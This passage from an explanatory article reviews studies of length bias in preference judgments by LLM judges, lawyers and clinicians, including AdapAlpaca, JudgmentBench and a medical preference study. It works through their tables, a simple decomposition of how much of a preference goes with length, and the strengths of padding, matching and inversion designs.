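Hu and colleagues also used AdapAlpaca to test the open Tülu 2 models before and after training with DPO, which tends to lengthen answers.

| Model size | Average length (words) | Win rate, ordinary reference | Win rate, matched reference |
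|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 → 283 | 3.6% → 8.3% | 5.8% → 9.0% |
| 13B | 193 → 277 | 4.4% → 10.8% | 8.1% → 13.2% |
| 70B | 184 → 267 | 7.3% → 15.7% | 10.9% → 17.9% |

The gain with matched references was at least half the gain with ordinary ones. It was 68% to 84% as large in percentage points, but the two series start from different levels, and on the log-odds scale used in Bradley–Terry models it was 53% to 67% as large.

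Matching answers by length has a drawback, which one of Hu and colleagues' own examples illustrates. Asked whether a tweet is offensive, the test model wrote more than 500 words. GPT-4 Turbo preferred this answer to the ordinary reference, although the question hardly needed such a long discussion. AdapAlpaca compares the answer with a reference of similar length. This can show which long answer is better, but it doesn't penalize a model for answering a simple question at length. Hu and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that lengthening or shortening a reference to fit a length band may change its quality.

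### Whether more information is always better

The reference answers provide a test, because the same model wrote all of them and only the requested length differed. An early version of *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* reports how each set fared against GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers.

| Requested length (words) | Average length | Average entropy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
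| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |
| No limit | 364 | 0.569 | 50.0% |

Information mass, measured by entropy, rose at every step, but by less and less. Each additional 100 words added about 0.034 to the entropy between the two shortest sets, but only 0.006 between the two longest. The win rate rose along with entropy up to about 700 words and then fell by four points. With 805 instructions, this drop is a little under two standard errors if the two results are independent, so it is only suggestive. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of desirability, such as lower consistency, in very long answers.

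The judge's peak at about 700 words is still nearly twice the length of the model's ordinary answers, and it is an average over many kinds of instruction. Information mass does not account for what the reader needs, so a correct but unwanted fact raises it as much as a useful one. But when readers want thoroughness, as in legal advice, a better answer may have to be longer.

### Lawyers judge the same pairs twice

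In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising American lawyers to compare documents written for 30 tasks from commercial practice, such as summarising a court order or advising a client on a merger. Claude Opus 4.6 was prompted to write each document at three levels, excellent, good and intermediate. Each prompt applied one level to six qualities, including analytical depth, precision, completeness and nuance. The researchers generated 50 versions of each document at each level so that the results would not depend on a single text. Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, made 1,530 comparisons between levels and preferred the higher level 66.9% of the time.

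The better outputs were also longer. In the typical task, excellent outputs were twice as long as intermediate ones and 1.4 times as long as good ones. A rule that always picked the longer output would have chosen the one from the higher level in 99.3% of the comparisons. So the lawyers' choices could reflect better analysis, greater length or both.

To separate these, Yang and colleagues reversed which output was longer. They kept the excellent output from a pair that a lawyer had already judged, and had Claude write the weaker one again at a target length of

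T = 2w_E − w_B,

where w_E is the number of words in the excellent output and w_B the number in the original weaker one. If the excellent output has 1,500 words and the intermediate one 750, the target is 2,250, so the gap of 750 words now runs the other way. The prompt still specified the lower level of quality and now also the length. The researchers accepted the first complete output that was within 5% of the target and longer than the excellent one.

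Twelve of the original lawyers then judged the altered versions of their own earlier pairs, in random order on the screen. This produced 300 matched judgments.

| Comparison | Judgments | Excellent output preferred, before | After | Drop in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 31.7 (14.6–46.9) |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 19.2 (4.3–33.8) |
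| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 26.7 (11.3–41.1) |

The lawyers went from clearly preferring the excellent outputs to preferring them less than half the time. With 300 judgments from only 12 people, the second figure is too uncertain to prove on its own that they now preferred the weaker outputs. The drop is much clearer because each lawyer is compared with himself or herself.

### How much of the advantage went with length

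Yang and colleagues divide the original advantage with a simple model. Let L be the part of the preference that goes with length and Q everything else that favours the excellent output. When that output is longer, the two add up. When it is shorter, length counts against it:

before = 50 + Q + L
after = 50 + Q − L.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives L = (70.3 − 43.7) / 2 = 13.3 points. Adding them gives Q = (70.3 + 43.7) / 2 − 50 = 7.0 points. The original advantage over chance was 20.3 points, so about 66% of it was associated with length, leaving 34%. Under this model, the lawyers would have preferred the excellent output 57% of the time if both outputs had been equally long.

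These shares are imprecise. The 95% interval for the remaining share runs from 5.8% to 56.5%, so length could account for between somewhat less than half and nearly all of the advantage. The interval allows for differences between lawyers but not for similarities between judgments on the same task, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

The model is also accurate only if nothing except the effect of length changes between the two rounds. A 2,250-word intermediate memo may well cover points that the 750-word version left out. If the new text added S points of real merit to the weaker outputs, the drop would equal 2L + S. With S at 10, L would be 8.3 points instead of 13.3, and its share of the original advantage would be 41% instead of 66%. If Claude had instead padded the documents to reach the target length and made them worse, S would be negative and length's share would be above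 66%. Regenerating the weaker outputs at their original length would have helped show whether a new version alone affected the lawyers' choices, but the experiment did not include this control.

Even L is not all bias. Yang and colleagues point out that longer outputs may contain more useful analysis, and that selecting texts by length may have changed their quality in other ways. The experiment shows that lawyers respond strongly either to length or to something Claude adds when it writes more, even when the prompt asks for lower quality.

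One result from the first round seems at odds with this. If length matters so much, a larger gap should have produced a stronger preference, but the share of choices for the higher level barely varied:

| Difference in length (words) | Higher level preferred |
|---|---|
| 3–337 | 64.0% |
| 337–595 | 67.1% |
| 596–961 | 70.7% |
| 962–3,171 | 65.7% |

A regression found no significant trend (p = 0.206). Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may respond to which output is longer, and much less to the size of the difference. Alternatively, relative length may matter more, as in Arena's formula, and its effect might not show up in a table of absolute differences.

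As an independent check on content, the same lawyers scored individual outputs from other tasks using rubrics, lists of specific points that legal experts had drawn up in advance. The higher-level output scored higher in only 54.2% of comparisons, with ties counting as half. On about three-quarters of the individual criteria, two outputs of different levels earned the same number of points. Either the longer documents added little that the experts had asked for, or the rubrics failed to capture qualities such as nuance and judgment, but the results don't show which. The rubrics also deduct points for faults such as irrelevant material and invented facts. When GPT-5.4 did the scoring, the higher-level outputs earned more points for what they contained, but deductions offset the gain.

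Time pressure may also have contributed. The median comparison took 1.9 minutes, compared with 4.7 minutes for scoring one output with a rubric. In half of the pairs, the longer output had about 600 or more extra words, which is more than most people read in two minutes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the lawyers may have been fast partly because they took shortcuts, such as favouring the longer text. AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers may have done the same, and ten years of legal practice does not seem to rule it out.

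### Preferred answers that are no better

Rating each medical answer separately can show whether the preferred one is also safer or more accurate. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons that more than 736 clinicians made between answers from 13 models. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy, with negative scores for clinically meaningful failures. The answers they preferred were longer than those they rejected.

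Longer answers also failed more often. When the researchers split the answers by length, 24.1% of ratings for the shorter group and 49.6% for the longer group were failures on accuracy. For harmlessness, the rates were 22.6% and 49.7%. Difficult cases may both call for long answers and cause more errors, so these figures alone don't establish that clinicians favour the answers most likely to be wrong. For example, failures on accuracy rose from 23.7% for short case descriptions to 38.7% for long ones. The models also faced different mixtures of questions, including a set of heart recordings on which about 90% of answers failed.

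Comparing ratings within a pair is more informative because both answers respond to the same question. In the 5,168 pairs with complete data, clinicians rarely chose an answer they had rated as worse.

| Rating of the chosen answer | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the rejected answer | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| Equal | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Worse | 4.0% | 2.1% |

In 19.8% of the pairs, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the safety criteria. The main problem is therefore that clinicians often judge the two answers equally safe and choose between them for other reasons. This is not necessarily an error, since a clinician may reasonably prefer the clearer or more complete of two safe answers. But the same clinician both voted and rated the answers, so liking one answer overall may have led them to rate it as safer, which would hide some conflicts between preference and safety.

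Elhassan and colleagues also measured how well different features predict the vote, using a statistic that is 0 when the features do not help and approaches 1 as prediction becomes perfect. Accuracy and harmlessness together reached 0.551, "surface" features 0.588, and all the features together 0.731. The researchers conclude that surface features explain slightly more of the preference than safety does.

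This result is weaker evidence about length than it seems, because the surface group combines length with the clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness. A complete answer is better in substance and may be longer for that reason. Adding the other features to accuracy and harmlessness also improved the statistic by only 0.180, so the safety ratings already predict most of what the surface features predict. A regression that measured the effect of length alone, controlling for completeness, would be closer to a test of length bias.

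*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* reports that models judging answers about images can favour the more informative answer over the correct one. In Hu and colleagues' terms, information mass then outweighs desirability, and the answer wins because of content that should not have helped it.

*GitSearch* (2026) found that length did not predict the ratings of community notes, the brief texts that add context to misleading social media posts, once the analysis controlled for the source. These notes are all short, so their lengths vary less than those of chatbot answers or legal memos can.

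### What padding, matching and inversion can identify

Experiments of this kind hold different things fixed, so the same judge can look biased in one and fair in another. The table shows the expected results for a judge that uses only content and for one that uses only length.

| Design | Change | Judge that goes by content | Judge that goes by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | One answer gains filler | Sees no improvement | Prefers the padded answer |
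| Matching | Both answers are about equally long | Prefers the better answer | Chooses at random |
| Inversion, added text is empty | The weaker answer becomes the longer one | Still prefers the better answer | Switches to the weaker answer |
| Inversion, added text is useful | The weaker answer becomes the longer one | May switch to the weaker answer | Switches to the weaker answer |

Padding tests give the clearest evidence of length bias, but only for the kind of filler they use. GPT-4 Turbo's judgments of answers pasted three times are weak evidence of how it would judge an answer padded with a fluent paragraph of generalities.

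Matching answers by length shows whether an answer is better than another of similar length. It cannot show why longer answers do better when lengths differ, because the advantage it removes comes from both useful content and bias. Matching narrowed people's preference for detailed answers over concise ones by 25 points, and that drop reflects both causes.

Of these designs, only inversion sets length against an intended difference in quality, so it shows how easily length can override quality. Its weakness, shown in the last row of the table, is that lengthening the weaker answer may also add substance. Both judges may then switch to preferring that answer, and the size of the drop no longer distinguishes them.

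Combining inversion with padding would help separate the effect of content from that of length. Lawyers could judge a third version of each weak memo, made by adding filler to the original text until it was as long as the regenerated memo. If their preference for the excellent output fell by 10 points with the filler version and by 26.7 with the regenerated one, about 17 points of the drop would come from the content Claude added rather than from the extra length. If it fell by nearly 26.7 points with both, length would be the more likely explanation.
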